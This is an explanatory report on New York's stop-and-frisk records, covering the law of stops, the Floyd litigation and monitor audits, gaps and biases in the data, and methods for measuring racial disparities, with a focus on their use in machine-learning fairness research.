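# New York's stop-and-frisk records as a test case for fairness in machine learning

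## What the stop-and-frisk records are and how researchers came to use them

Stop-and-frisk is a police practice in which an officer briefly detains a person on suspicion of a crime, asks questions and sometimes pats the person down for weapons. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) used it on a very large scale in the 2000s and early 2010s. Officers must fill in a form after each stop, and the department publishes the forms' contents as data files with one row per stop. The files now cover more than five million stops since 2003.

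Lawyers and social scientists first used the records to argue over whether the police discriminate by race. Computer scientists later used them to study fairness in machine learning, a field that examines whether programs that learn from past data treat some groups of people worse than others. The records give these researchers real data on millions of decisions by police officers, including the race and sex of the people involved and what each officer found.

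### The law of stops, frisks and searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To arrest someone, police need "probable cause", meaning substantial evidence that the person committed a crime. In Terry v. Ohio (1968) the Supreme Court allowed a shorter detention on weaker grounds. Police in Cleveland had watched three men who seemed to be studying a building in order to rob it. They stopped the men, patted them down and found concealed weapons on two. According to the National Constitution Center's *Terry v. Ohio*, the Court concluded that police may stop a person whom they reasonably suspect of a crime, and may frisk that person if they reasonably believe he is armed. Chief Justice Earl Warren argued that officers on the street have to act quickly on what they see, so they cannot be required to get a warrant first. Justice William O. Douglas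 dissented, arguing that the ruling gave an officer more power than a judge, who cannot authorize a search without probable cause.

An encounter with a police officer becomes a stop when a reasonable person would not feel free to end it. The federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) set out this test in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, the main court ruling on the New York practice. She cited earlier cases in which an appeals court found a stop when an officer twice ordered someone to "hold on a second" and the person obeyed the second order, but not when two officers in a dormitory lobby asked a person to show them his hands.

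A lawful stop requires "reasonable suspicion". The officer must have more than a hunch, and must be able to point to specific facts that, with sensible inferences, suggest this particular person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. The test is objective, so the officer's private motives do not matter. Courts weigh all the facts together, so several innocent-looking details can add up to reasonable suspicion. The standard is lower than probable cause and, as Scheindlin noted, considerably lower than "more likely than not". Courts describe it in words and not as a percentage, which makes it awkward to compare with a computer model's percentage estimates of suspicion.

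A frisk is a pat-down of the outer clothing. To frisk someone, an officer needs grounds beyond those for the stop, namely reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous. The officer may frisk only for his own protection, not to look for evidence. A search goes further, into pockets or bags. If an officer feels something during a frisk that he reasonably suspects is a weapon, he may reach in and take it out. He may also seize other contraband if its identity is obvious to the touch. To search further, he needs probable cause or the person's consent.

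New York courts also apply their own four-level scheme for encounters begun by the police. The state's highest court established it in People v. De Bour (1976), with a separate requirement for each level. The New York Appellate Digest describes the lower levels in its account of a later decision.

1. An officer may request information if there is an objective, credible reason, which need not point to crime. A law journal article, *Stops Frisks and Police*, gives the example of asking passers-by about a lost child.
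2. With a "founded suspicion" of criminal activity, an officer may ask more intrusive questions. Lawyers call this the common-law right of inquiry. At this level, as at Level 1, the person may refuse to answer and walk away.
3. With reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a felony or misdemeanor, an officer may forcibly stop and detain the person. This is New York's counterpart to the Terry stop.
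4. With probable cause, an officer may make an arrest.

The scheme remains in force. In *People v Johnson*, Chief Judge Wilson (2023) started from it when considering the case of a man whom police had stopped and frisked after he got out of a parked car. Scheindlin observed that the state's De Bour levels protect people more than the Fourth Amendment in some respects and less in others, and that an encounter that satisfies De Bour is still unlawful if it violates the Fourth Amendment.

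According to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*, the NYPD had to publish data only on Level 3 encounters, or Terry stops, until July 2024. A city law, the How Many Stops Act, then extended reporting to Levels 1 and 2. Nearly all research on stop-and-frisk therefore covers only the Level 3 encounters that officers wrote up.

### From the Daniels lawsuit to the federal monitor

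Litigation shaped much of the records' present form. In February 1999, officers of the NYPD's Street Crime Unit shot and killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed immigrant, which drew attention to how the unit treated black and Hispanic New Yorkers. The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, sued the city that year in Daniels v. City of New York, alleging racial profiling and unlawful stops. The city settled in December 2003 and agreed to a written policy against racial profiling, audits of stops, and a revised form for officers to document stops more accurately.

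In 2007 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study of racial disparities in the 2006 stops under a contract with the New York City Police Foundation. Other researchers then wanted to see the figures for themselves, but they had to wait until June 2008, when a national data archive issued the 2006 records, credited to the NYPD (2008). The department's web page, *Stop, Question and Frisk Data*, now has a file for every year from 2003 on, with code books that explain the columns. City law separately requires the department to post quarterly counts by precinct, race and gender.

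The number of stops more than quadrupled between 2003 and 2011. *Stop-and-Frisk Data*, the New York Civil Liberties Union's compilation of police figures, lists 160,851 stops in 2003, 313,523 in 2004 and 685,724 in 2011, the peak. Scheindlin later found that commanders had pressed officers to make more stops, and that officers risked penalties if they made too few.

Her ruling came out of a second lawsuit, Floyd v. City of New York. Four men, including David Floyd, filed it in January 2008 and later represented everyone in the same position. Scheindlin heard the case without a jury over nine weeks in the spring of 2013 and ruled on August 12. The case covered 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, more than 80 percent of them stops of black or Hispanic people. Nobody could examine each stop, so the plaintiffs relied mainly on a statistical analysis of the stop forms by their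 expert, Jeffrey Fagan. Twelve people also testified about nineteen times they had been stopped. Scheindlin found that nine of those stops were unconstitutional from the start and that five more became unconstitutional when police frisked the person. She found that the plaintiffs had not proved their case in the other five.

Scheindlin held the city liable under the Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments. Under the Fourth, she found that officers had made at least 200,000 stops without reasonable suspicion, and she thought the true number was far higher. The Fourteenth guarantees equal protection of the laws, but a racial disparity alone does not violate it. A plaintiff has to show that officials acted at least partly *because of* race, and Scheindlin concluded that they had. The department had an unwritten policy of stopping "the right people", which in practice meant young black and Hispanic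 men, on the ground that such men appeared often in local crime complaints. She called this "indirect racial profiling". The police may use race when a description of a specific suspect includes it, but they may not treat a whole group as suspect because of what some of its members have done. She did not consider whether stop-and-frisk reduces crime, since an effective practice can still be unconstitutional.

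In October 2013 an appeals court suspended the ruling and removed Scheindlin from the case, citing remarks in court and press interviews that put her impartiality in question. The appeals court never decided whether her findings were right. A new mayor, Bill de Blasio, took office in January 2014, the city dropped its appeal, and her findings stood, along with her order for an independent monitor. The monitor reports to the district court on whether the NYPD obeys the Constitution.

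By then the number of stops was already falling. The NYCLU counts 532,911 stops in 2012, 191,851 in 2013 and 45,787 in 2014, with a low of 8,947 in 2021 and a rise to 25,386 in 2024. An NYPD spokesperson quoted by the Amsterdam News (2026) put the total for 2025 at under 30,000. These figures count only reported stops, and officers still fail to report a substantial share. The legal dispute also continues. In *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, the current monitor, Mylan Denerstein (2026), told the court that the department had still not reached substantial compliance after twelve years of oversight. Her team judged 11 percent of the stops it audited from the first half of 2025 to be unlawful, while the officers' supervisors had flagged 1 percent of the same stops.

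### One stop record, field by field

For most of this history, officers recorded stops on a paper form, the UF-250, and clerks typed its contents into a database. The form became electronic in 2017. The yearly files have over 100 columns, but most research relies on a couple of dozen. The record below is invented, but its fields are real and come from the years with the most stops.

| Field | Entry |
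|---|---|
| Date and time | June 15, 2012, 9:40 p.m. |
| Place | 75th Precinct, Brooklyn; on the street |
| Sex | Male |
| Race | Black |
| Age | 22 |
| Build | Medium |
| Suspected crime | Criminal possession of a weapon |
| Reasons for the stop | Furtive movements; high-crime area |
| Frisked | Yes |
| Searched | No |
| Weapon found | No |
| Arrested | No |

The first six rows describe the setting and the person stopped. The officer fills them in, so the entries for "race" and "build" may not match the person's own description. The suspected crime should be the offense that prompted the stop, but by 2009 officers were failing to name a specific one on 36 percent of forms.

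Officers recorded their reasons for a stop by ticking boxes on a form. Scheindlin reported that they ticked "high crime area" on roughly 55 percent of forms and "furtive movements" on roughly 42 percent, and she considered both terms vague. One officer testified that a furtive movement could include changing direction, being fidgety or looking over one's shoulder. Fagan did not count stops with only these two boxes ticked as apparently unjustified, which Scheindlin thought too cautious. A later version of the form dropped both boxes, along with "suspicious bulge", and officers now have to describe what they saw in their own words, Newsday reported in *NYPD's new stop-and-frisk forms require officers to explain motives*. An analyst combining early and late years therefore has to deal with columns that end partway through the data.

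The last four rows record what happened next. The invented stop led to no further action, as did 88 percent of the 4.4 million stops in the Floyd case. Six percent of stops ended in an arrest and another 6 percent in a summons, an order to appear in court. Officers frisked the person in 52 percent of stops and found a weapon in 1.5 percent of those frisks.

Suppose someone wants a program that predicts, before an officer acts, whether a stop like this one will turn up a weapon. Such a program is a **classifier**, because it sorts cases into classes, here "weapon" and "no weapon". It bases its predictions on **features**, such as the hour, the precinct, the suspected crime and the ticked reasons. The outcome it predicts is the **label**, which for this record is the "no" next to "weapon found". To train the classifier, a programmer supplies many thousands of past records with their labels,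 and an algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until the predictions fit those labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier can then give a new case, whose label is unknown, a score, say a 2 percent chance of a weapon. Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score at which the police would act. If the threshold were 5 percent, they would not stop a person who scored 2 percent.

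A program meant to inform the decision to stop someone cannot use the frisk, search and arrest columns as features, because those events come after that decision. The programmer also chose the label, and could have trained the classifier to predict arrests by picking "arrested" instead of "weapon found".

Race and sex are the **protected attributes** here, the characteristics by which an analyst groups people to check the classifier for unfairness. A protected attribute may or may not also be a feature. If race is a feature, the classifier can raise its estimate for one man because of what officers found on other men of his race, which is uncomfortably close to the reasoning that Scheindlin rejected. Leaving race out does not fully solve this problem, because the precinct alone reveals a good deal about the race of the people who live there. The analyst needs the race column in either case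 to compare the classifier's errors between racial groups.

### Why fairness researchers took up the records

Researchers use the files partly because they are free, large and available without special permission. *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)* (2020), which presents methods for detecting and reducing bias in classifiers, uses the 2012 file because it has enough entries for training. The file has 532,911 rows and 112 columns, which came down to 477,840 rows and 33 columns after cleaning and selection. The other dataset the paper describes, a set of 1994 census records known as Adult, has 48,842 entries.

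The files also record race and sex directly, which is less common than one might expect. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Alessandro Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of German Credit, a popular set of loan records. Many fairness papers treat sex as its protected attribute, although existing documentation shows that the data do not reliably reveal anyone's sex.

In the Floyd ruling, a court found that the police had discriminated, whereas with most datasets researchers can only suspect that past decisions were unfair. Researchers can therefore use the stop-and-frisk records to study what a program learns from biased decisions without having to assume the bias. But the ruling concerns the department's policy and the stops taken together, and the files don't show which individual stops were unlawful or which ones an officer would not have made had the person been white.

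Fabris and colleagues documented over 200 datasets used in more than 500 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021. Their entry for the stop records, "Stop, Question and Frisk", cites only five articles, whereas the Adult dataset appeared in 118 and COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida, in 81. The entry gives the size as about one million records, but the yearly counts for the period it names, 2003 to 2020, add up to about 5.1 million.

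The five articles cover five tasks. The first is *fairness evaluation*, which measures how unequally a decision or a model treats different groups. The second is *fair classification*, which trains a classifier under an added requirement, such as similar error rates for black and white people. The other three are variants of fair classification. *Fair classification under unawareness* deals with cases where the protected attribute is hidden from the classifier or missing altogether. *Robust fair classification* aims for a model that stays fair when its training data are flawed or do not match the people it will later be used on. *Preference-based fair classification* replaces equal treatment with a test of, roughly, whether each group prefers its own results to those it would get under another group's rule.

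## Checking what the records contain and what they miss

Each row exists because an officer decided to stop someone and then to record the stop. The officer also chose which reasons to give, often after learning how the encounter ended, and entered them on the version of the form in use that year. An analyst needs to know how much each of these choices distorts the data, because some distortions are large enough to reverse a finding.

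### Stops without a record

Scheindlin's 2013 orders require officers to complete a record for every Terry stop. Early audits relied on radio traffic and arrest reports, and were poor at catching stops that officers hadn't recorded. Body-worn cameras gave the monitor a better way to find them. The NYPD had extended the cameras citywide by the end of 2018, and since 2021 officers have had to film nearly all street encounters and label the investigative ones with their De Bour level. An officer who labels a video Level 2 is in effect claiming that the person was free to leave and that no stop record was required. The monitor's team can check that claim by watching the video.

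*Twenty-Second Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2024) describes the procedure. Each quarter the team drew 225 videos: 50 labeled Level 1, 100 labeled Level 2, 25 labeled Level 3 and 50 with no label. It took many Level 2 videos because officers were most likely to have mislabeled a stop there, and few Level 3 videos because almost all of those had a record. In the 2023 sample, 52 of the 400 Level 2 videos showed a stop, and officers had filed records for nine of those stops. Of the 100 Level 3 videos, 64 showed a stop, and 62 of those had a record. The department's lawyers reviewed the 2023 findings and agreed in over 90% of cases that a stop had taken place.

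Across the whole sample, officers had failed to report 31 percent of stops in 2022 and 41 percent in 2023. The Independent Monitor's *Twenty-Fourth Report* (2025) puts the share for 2022 to 2024 at about 38 percent. These percentages are not citywide rates, because the team deliberately took a disproportionate number of videos from the category with the worst reporting. To get a citywide rate from a *stratified* sample like this one, which has a set number of videos from each category, an analyst has to weight each video by the number of videos it represents.

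Suppose a city has 10,000 videos labeled "stop" and 2,000 labeled "inquiry", and auditors watch 100 of each.

| | "Stop" videos | "Inquiry" videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in the city | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Videos watched | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Stops found | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Stops found without a record | 4 | 16 | 20 (20%) |
| Estimated stops in the city | 8,000 | 400 | 8,400 |
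| Estimated stops without a record | 400 | 320 | 720 (8.6%) |

Each "stop" video stands for 100 videos and each "inquiry" video for only 20, so weighting lowers the unreported share from 20 percent to 8.6 percent. Weighting can also raise the share. If the city had 100,000 "inquiry" videos, the estimate from the same audit would be 28,000 stops, with 16,400 of them (59 percent) unreported.

According to the Independent Monitor's summary, officers had filed no record for 26 percent of the stops in the 2025 audit sample. After weighting, which the monitor's team added in the corrected version of its Thirty-Third Report, published on October 6, 2026, the estimate is 18 percent, or more than 5,500 stops. The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD Continues to Flout Oversight, Fails to Report Almost 10K Stops* predates the correction, but Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*,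 repeated "almost 10,000" two days after it. That number probably comes from the uncorrected version, and analysts should use the corrected one. Denerstein (2026), in *Thirty-Second Report*, also gives a figure of 18 percent, but it is unweighted, covers only the last quarter of 2025, and is based on 7 unreported stops out of 38.

Weighting removes one error but makes the estimate depend on very few cases. Officers recorded 3.9 million Level 1 videos in 2023 and the team watched 200, so each video watched represented about 19,600. Two of the 200 showed a stop, or 1 percent, which scales up to about 40,000 videos. With so small a count, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 percent, or roughly 5,000 to 140,000 videos.

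A count of videos can also overstate the number of stops, because several officers often film the same encounter. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *New Monitor's Report Shows Vast Underreporting of Stops by NYPD* (2024), a staff attorney spoke of up to 40,000 unreported *stops* a year. Denerstein assumed five cameras per encounter for illustration and arrived at about 13,000 additional stops, counting unlabeled videos as well as Level 1.

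In a separate study, Kathleen Doherty and Annie Chen of the City University of New York (CUNY) had retired state judges, rather than the monitor's team, review footage from March 16 to May 15, 2022. Denerstein (2025) submitted the results to the court in *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk*. The researchers counted a stop as unreported only if two judges agreed. The first sample consisted of encounters that officers had labeled as stops or for which a stop record existed. Officers must file a record for each person they stop, but they had filed none for 23 percent of the people stopped in this sample.

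The second sample consisted of encounters that officers had labeled low-level, and the judges found an unreported stop in 3 percent of them. Officers recorded about 200,000 such encounters in the two months, so if the sample was typical, some 6,000 included an unreported stop. By the NYCLU's count, officers reported only 15,102 stops in all of 2022. The monitor's weighted estimate that officers reported 60 percent of stops that year implies far fewer missing ones. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and the true number for 2022 remains uncertain. The CUNY figures also suggest that about three cameras filmed each low-level encounter. Using three instead of five would raise the monitor's 13,000 to more than 20,000.

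For research on discrimination, it matters whether the missing stops resemble the reported ones. In the first CUNY sample, they largely did. Black and Hispanic people made up 86 percent of the unreported stops and 90 percent of the reported ones, and the judges found both groups of stops constitutional at almost the same rate. Reporting varied more between police units. In the monitor's 2023 audit, patrol officers filed records for 50 of 76 stops, while Neighborhood Safety Teams, which look for illegal guns, filed them for 7 of 15. Comparisons between units, or between precincts with and without these teams, therefore rely on records that omit different shares of stops.

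Underreporting also distorts trends over time. Reported stops rose by 68 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 15,102 to 25,386. Over the same period, the monitor's weighted reporting rate rose from 60 to 82 percent. Dividing each count by its rate gives about 25,200 stops in 2022 and 31,000 in 2024, an increase of 23 percent. On these figures, most of the apparent growth came from better reporting.

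All of these estimates omit stops during which no officer turned on a camera, as well as every stop from the years before the cameras. Officers made most of the stops in the files during those earlier years, and fairness researchers have taken much of their data from them. For recent years, auditors may soon be able to check far more footage, because Stanford researchers found that models can distinguish stops from lower-level encounters by the language used, in a study the Independent Monitor (2026) sent to the court.

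### Reasons written after the stop

Officers record their reasons for a stop afterwards, when they know whether there was a weapon and that a supervisor may read the form. An officer who has just pulled a gun from a jacket has good reason to tick "suspicious bulge", even if the bulge played little part in the decision to stop. If a model uses these reasons to estimate how suspicious the situation was, the estimate may partly reflect what the officer found, not just what the officer saw before the stop.

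Jeffrey Fagan's work for the Floyd plaintiffs found that officers ticked "high crime area" about equally often whether the area's crime rate was high, average or low, which suggests that some boxes meant little. *Following the Script* (Fagan and Geller 2015) analyzed the reasons officers gave in millions of New York stops and found that they repeatedly used certain combinations, which varied with the neighborhood and the person stopped. Fagan and Geller called these combinations "scripts" of suspicion, meaning ready-made accounts that officers apply to a person instead of describing what that person did.

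Repetition alone does not prove that an account is false. A form with a limited set of boxes produces repeated combinations, and people who carry guns in their waistbands may well behave alike. Repetition is harder to excuse in the narratives that officers now write, because they choose their own words. *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) reproduces several narratives with similar wording. On January 7, 2025, two officers from the same team in the 48th Precinct described stops 18 minutes apart. Each wrote that a man had looked at the police vehicle, become nervous and walked faster, and that a straight-edged object "at least 3 inches long and dense" made his clothing stretch. Each took the object for the slide or barrel of a gun. The first man had no weapon, and the second had a toy pistol. The same supervisor reviewed both accounts.

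That report covers three kinds of specialized unit: Neighborhood Safety Teams, Public Safety Teams and Community Response Teams. Their officers patrol in unmarked cars and mostly look for crime themselves instead of answering emergency calls. The department disbanded the Public Safety Teams in November 2025. The monitor's team compared 603 stops by these units in 2025 with 897 stops by other officers, and judged a larger share of the units' actions unlawful at every stage.

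| Unlawful in 2025 | Specialized units | Other officers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 17% (100 of 603) | 6% (55 of 897) |
| Frisks | 31% (137 of 437) | 17% (56 of 339) |
| Searches | 38% (114 of 298) | 21% (100 of 467) |

Part of the gap reflects the kind of stop these units make. When their officers acted on their own observations, 20 percent of stops were unlawful, compared with 7 percent when they responded to a radio call. The CUNY judges found a similar difference in 2022, when they considered 46 percent of self-initiated stops unconstitutional, compared with 11 percent of stops that began with a call for service or a witness at the scene. An officer who responds to a call usually has a description from someone else, so there is evidence beyond the officer's own account. For a self-initiated stop, the officer's written reason may be the only evidence of what prompted it.

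The monitor's rates of unlawful stops are probably too low. Her team accepts an officer's written reason unless the video clearly contradicts it, and it is not a contradiction if a reported bulge can't be seen on video. A stock phrase that would justify a stop if true will therefore often pass. The rates also leave out stops that officers did not report.

The outcomes suggest that the team's judgments of lawfulness reflect real differences between encounters. Denerstein looked at stops that specialized units had initiated themselves on suspicion of weapon possession. Frisks the team judged lawful led to a weapon arrest in 21 of 217 cases, compared with 1 of 113 for those it judged unlawful. The difference between lawful and unlawful stops was smaller, 8.7 percent against 3.6 percent, and could easily be due to chance. The team could also see how each encounter ended, which may have influenced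 its view of whether the encounter was justified.

An analyst can't rely on the department's own reviews to weed out bad records, because supervisors approve almost everything. Supervisors found that 11 of the 1,178 reported stops in the CUNY sample lacked reasonable suspicion, while the judges found that 117 did. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Denerstein, supervisors judged 8 percent of frisks unlawful, and the monitor's team judged 24 percent unlawful. The department's separate audit section came closer to the monitor's findings overall, but from March 2023 it did not check stops by the citywide Community Response Team, and from September 2025 until March 2026 it did not check stops by any Community Response Team.

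Researchers can most safely use the reasons column to study what officers say, including how often they rely on a vague phrase and how their explanations differ by race. The column cannot by itself establish that two people behaved alike, which many tests for discrimination require.

### Changes to the form

The switch to an electronic form in 2017 changed the columns in the public files, along with their names and codes, even though the yearly files look like one continuous series. The new form replaced boxes such as "furtive movements" with written narratives, which the public files leave out. For recent years, the monitor can compare an officer's full account with video, but outside researchers have less information than they do for 2012.

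Merging the years carelessly produces false findings. If a program fills in a missing "furtive movements" column with "no", a classifier will treat every stop from those years as one without furtive movements. Researchers can avoid this by tabulating every column by year before combining them, then either keeping only the columns whose meaning stayed the same or analyzing the periods separately. They also need to check columns that kept the same name, because a new set of permitted answers can shift the totals even if the stops themselves did not change.

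Discarding incomplete rows can also distort the data. The 2020 study of classifier bias mentioned earlier lost about one in ten of its 2012 rows this way. If officers leave more blanks on the forms for one racial group than another, dropping those rows changes the racial makeup of the data. Comparing the race, sex and precinct of the discarded rows with those of the rest takes a few minutes and would reveal this.

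Even when a column stays the same, what it measures can change. Six percent of the stops in the Floyd case ended in an arrest. In the monitor's 2025 audit, 35 percent did (524 of 1,500), although that sample includes extra stops by some units. Officers may now make fewer stops on weak grounds. They may also be less likely to write up a stop that came to nothing, which would raise the arrest rate in the records without any improvement in police judgment. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because it covers only reported stops. In either case, a model trained on stops from 2012 would badly underestimate the chance that a recorded stop today ends in an arrest.

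The How Many Stops Act added another break in the records, because officers now have to do some paperwork even when they call a stop "Level 2". Denerstein suggested in 2024 that this might reduce mislabeling. The weighted reporting rate was much higher for 2024 than for 2022, but the law took effect halfway through 2024, and the monitor was also pressing the department to improve.

### People the police never stopped

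Even perfect stop records would leave out the people whom officers noticed but didn't stop. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this omission can hide discrimination in what happens after a stop.

Police watch 1,000 white and 1,000 black people. In each group, 100 people give serious grounds for suspicion, and police stop all of them. Police also stop 100 white people and 300 black people on thin grounds. They frisk 80 percent of the people stopped on serious grounds, whatever their race. Of those stopped on thin grounds, they frisk 10 percent of the white people and 20 percent of the black people.

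| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped on serious grounds | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped on thin grounds | 100 | 300 |
| Frisked, serious grounds | 80 | 80 |
| Frisked, thin grounds | 10 | 60 |
| Frisked as a share of people stopped | 90 of 200 (45%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
| Frisked as a share of people watched | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

Police in this city treat black people worse than white people, or no better, at every step. They are quicker to stop black people on weak grounds and quicker to frisk them once stopped. Yet an analyst who has only the stop records will find that officers frisk 45 percent of the white people they stop and 35 percent of the black people, and may conclude that any bias is against white people. This happens because police make more stops of black people on weak grounds, and few of those stops lead to a frisk. The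 extra stops lower the frisk rate for black people, which makes police appear more lenient toward them.

Suppose the two groups behave alike. If the 400 black people who were stopped had been white, police would have stopped only 200 of them, 100 on serious grounds and 100 on thin grounds, and frisked 90. They actually frisked 140. Race therefore raised the frisk rate of these 400 people from 22.5 percent to 35 percent, an increase of 12.5 percentage points, while the simple comparison wrongly shows a decrease of 10 points.

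In the example, police would not have made half of the stops of black people had those people been white. Real records do not show that share, because no column marks these stops. Knox and his colleagues proved that without the share, or a strong assumption in its place, researchers cannot calculate the effect of race on later police behavior from the records, even for the people stopped. They derived a range of possible effects for any given value of the share, which researchers have to estimate from other evidence. They applied this method to New York stops that the economist Roland Fryer had analyzed in a study of police use of force, and found that the usual comparison could greatly understate the effect of race.

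Their ranges also depend on assumptions. One is that the records capture every encounter in which officers use force. Another is that police never stop a white person they would have let pass if that person were black. A third is that officers are at least as likely to use force on people they would stop regardless of race as on people they stop only because of race. A fourth is that the records contain enough detail to make the black and white people whom police encounter comparable. The audits of body-camera footage give reason to doubt that New York's records capture every encounter involving force, at least for minor uses of force during stops that officers did not report.

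Johann Gaebler, William Cai and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. They argued that a biased first decision need not prevent researchers from detecting bias in a second one. Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people police have arrested. If the data include everything that bears on the charge, a researcher can detect bias by the prosecutor by comparing similar cases involving people of different races, even if the arrests themselves were biased. The same approach works in the frisk example, provided the analyst can tell serious cases from thin ones. The rates are 80 percent for both groups in serious cases, but 10 percent for one group and 20 percent for the other in thin cases, which shows the unequal treatment.

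Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied in a working paper that the condition this approach relies on will rarely hold when police discriminate in whom they stop, except when separate errors happen to cancel out. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since Gaebler and colleagues' method isolates bias in the second decision, while Knox and his colleagues also want to count frisks that would never have happened without a biased stop. The more practical difficulty for New York is data quality. A prosecutor works from a case file compiled by others, and researchers can often read much of it. A police officer decides on the stop and the frisk within moments of each other and then writes the only account of both, so an analyst would have to trust the officer's recorded reasons to separate serious grounds from weak ones.

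In *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, Qingyuan Zhao, Luke Keele and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that requires less from the records. It compares the risk to black and white people across all encounters with police, including those that do not lead to a stop. In the example, police frisk 35 percent of the black people they stop and 45 percent of the white people, a ratio of 0.78. They stop black people at twice the rate of white people, 40 percent compared with 20 percent. Multiplying 0.78 by 2 gives 1.56, the ratio of the 14 percent and 9 percent in the last row of the table. Zhao and colleagues reanalyzed the New York records this way and also found that the simple comparison could severely understate the disparity in police violence.

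The correction depends on the factor of 2, which cannot be calculated from the stop records because it requires an estimate of how many people of each race the police encountered. A model trained to predict weapons has a related problem, known as selective labels, because nobody knows what officers would have found on the people they let pass.

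## Measuring racial and sex disparities in who is stopped

Police recorded 26,405 stops in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, according to the Red Hook Star-Revue's *A year of data reveals continuing racial disparities in NYPD encounters*. The latest full breakdown by race is for 2024. The table compares it with the breakdown for 2011, when stops peaked, and with the city's racial makeup.

| Group | Stops in 2011 | Stops in 2024 | City population |
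|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 51% | 58% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 33% | 30% | 29% |
| White | 9% | 5% | 33% |
| Men | 93% | over 90% | 48% |
| Women | 7% | under 10% | 52% |

The racial shares of stops are the NYCLU's published counts divided by all stops in the year. The NYCLU's own percentages are slightly higher (60 percent black in 2024), probably because it leaves out records that give no race. The racial shares of the population come from the NYCLU's *A Closer Look at Stop-and-Frisk in NYC* and are a little dated, since recent census estimates put the black share closer to 20 percent.

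Stops have become far rarer for everyone, but the ratio between groups' stop rates has grown. *Twentieth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2024) puts the rate for black residents at 55.5 stops per 1,000 in 2013 and 5.2 in 2022. For white, Asian and other residents together, the rate fell from 7.7 to 0.4. The gap between the groups shrank from 48 stops per 1,000 residents to 5, while the ratio rose from about 7 to about 13. When one rate is as low as 0.4, a difference of a few hundred stops changes the ratio considerably, so an analyst should report the gap as well.

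Neither figure explains why the disparity exists. Officers may hold black people to a harsher standard or work mostly in places where many black people live, or the groups may differ in how often they do things that would make any officer suspicious. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing the people stopped with a benchmark population, comparing how often stops succeed for each group, and estimating the level of suspicion at which officers act.

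### Residents, arrests and suspects as benchmarks

The ideal benchmark would be everyone a fair officer would have stopped. Nobody has such a list, so analysts use a substitute, most often the city's residents. Residents are easy to count but a poor match for the people police see, because some people spend more time on the street than others and many of those stopped in a neighborhood do not live there. Police also patrol some neighborhoods much more heavily.

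Patrol patterns alone can produce a large disparity. Suppose a city has two precincts, and the officers in each one ignore race completely.

| | Black residents | Black people stopped | White residents | White people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct A (police stop 10%) | 8,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Precinct B (police stop 2%) | 2,000 | 40 | 8,000 | 160 |
| City | 10,000 | 840 (8.4%) | 10,000 | 360 (3.6%) |

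Citywide, police stop black residents at 2.3 times the rate of white residents, although the two rates are identical within each precinct. An analyst who compares people within precincts will correctly conclude that the officers on the street treat everyone alike. But adjusting for precinct also hides any discrimination in where commanders send officers, such as sending more to precinct A because its residents are black.

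To estimate how much local conditions explain racial disparities in stops, the monitor's team divided the city into some 6,300 census block groups, the smallest areas with reliable population figures. It predicted monthly stops in 2021 and 2022 from the previous month's crime, the level of poverty and related disadvantage, the borough and the year. Adjusting for crime, disadvantage and borough lowered the average stop rate by 26 percent for black people and by about 2.5 percent for white and other people, but most of the difference between the groups remained. The comparison is rough because the model with these adjustments used about a sixth fewer observations. Denerstein also found that a small number of places accounted for much of the disparity. In four block groups, police stopped black people at least 50 times where the model predicted fewer than 10 stops. She cautioned that exceeding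 the prediction doesn't make those stops unjustified, since the model doesn't include what officers saw.

Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss (2007) used a benchmark closer to crime in their *Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy*. They studied about 125,000 stops from January 1998 to March 1999, which predate the public files. As a stand-in for each group's involvement in crime, they took the number of arrests of its members in the same precinct in 1997. Leaving aside a constant and random variation, their model is:

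log(expected stops) = log(past arrests) + precinct effect + race effect

Suppose police in one precinct had arrested 100 white and 300 black people, and then stopped 150 white and 900 black people. That is 1.5 stops per past arrest for white people and 3 for black people. In a quieter precinct the figures are 0.5 and 1. The precinct effect accounts for officers in the first precinct making three times as many stops relative to arrests. The race effect is the remaining difference, a ratio of 2 in both precincts. The model is also *hierarchical*, so estimates for precincts with few stops are pulled toward the citywide pattern, and a few unusual stops can't change the result much.

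Citywide figures, not adjusted for precinct, show that police stopped black people 23 percent more often than white people relative to past arrests, and Hispanic people 39 percent more often. The model, fitted separately for each type of suspected crime, estimated that police stopped both groups about twice as often as white people, relative to arrests, for violent crimes and weapons. For property and drug crimes, which prompted fewer stops, police stopped black people less often than white people relative to arrests. Pooling all the crimes averages these opposite patterns, which helps explain why the citywide disparities look small.

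Police also make the arrests used in this benchmark. If 100 white and 100 black people commit the same crime, and police arrest 30 of the white people and 60 of the black people, an analyst who measures offending by arrests will conclude that black people offend twice as often. Police could then stop twice as many black people as white people, and the benchmark would show no disparity. Where past arrests were biased against black people, the ratio of 2 understates the disparity in stops.

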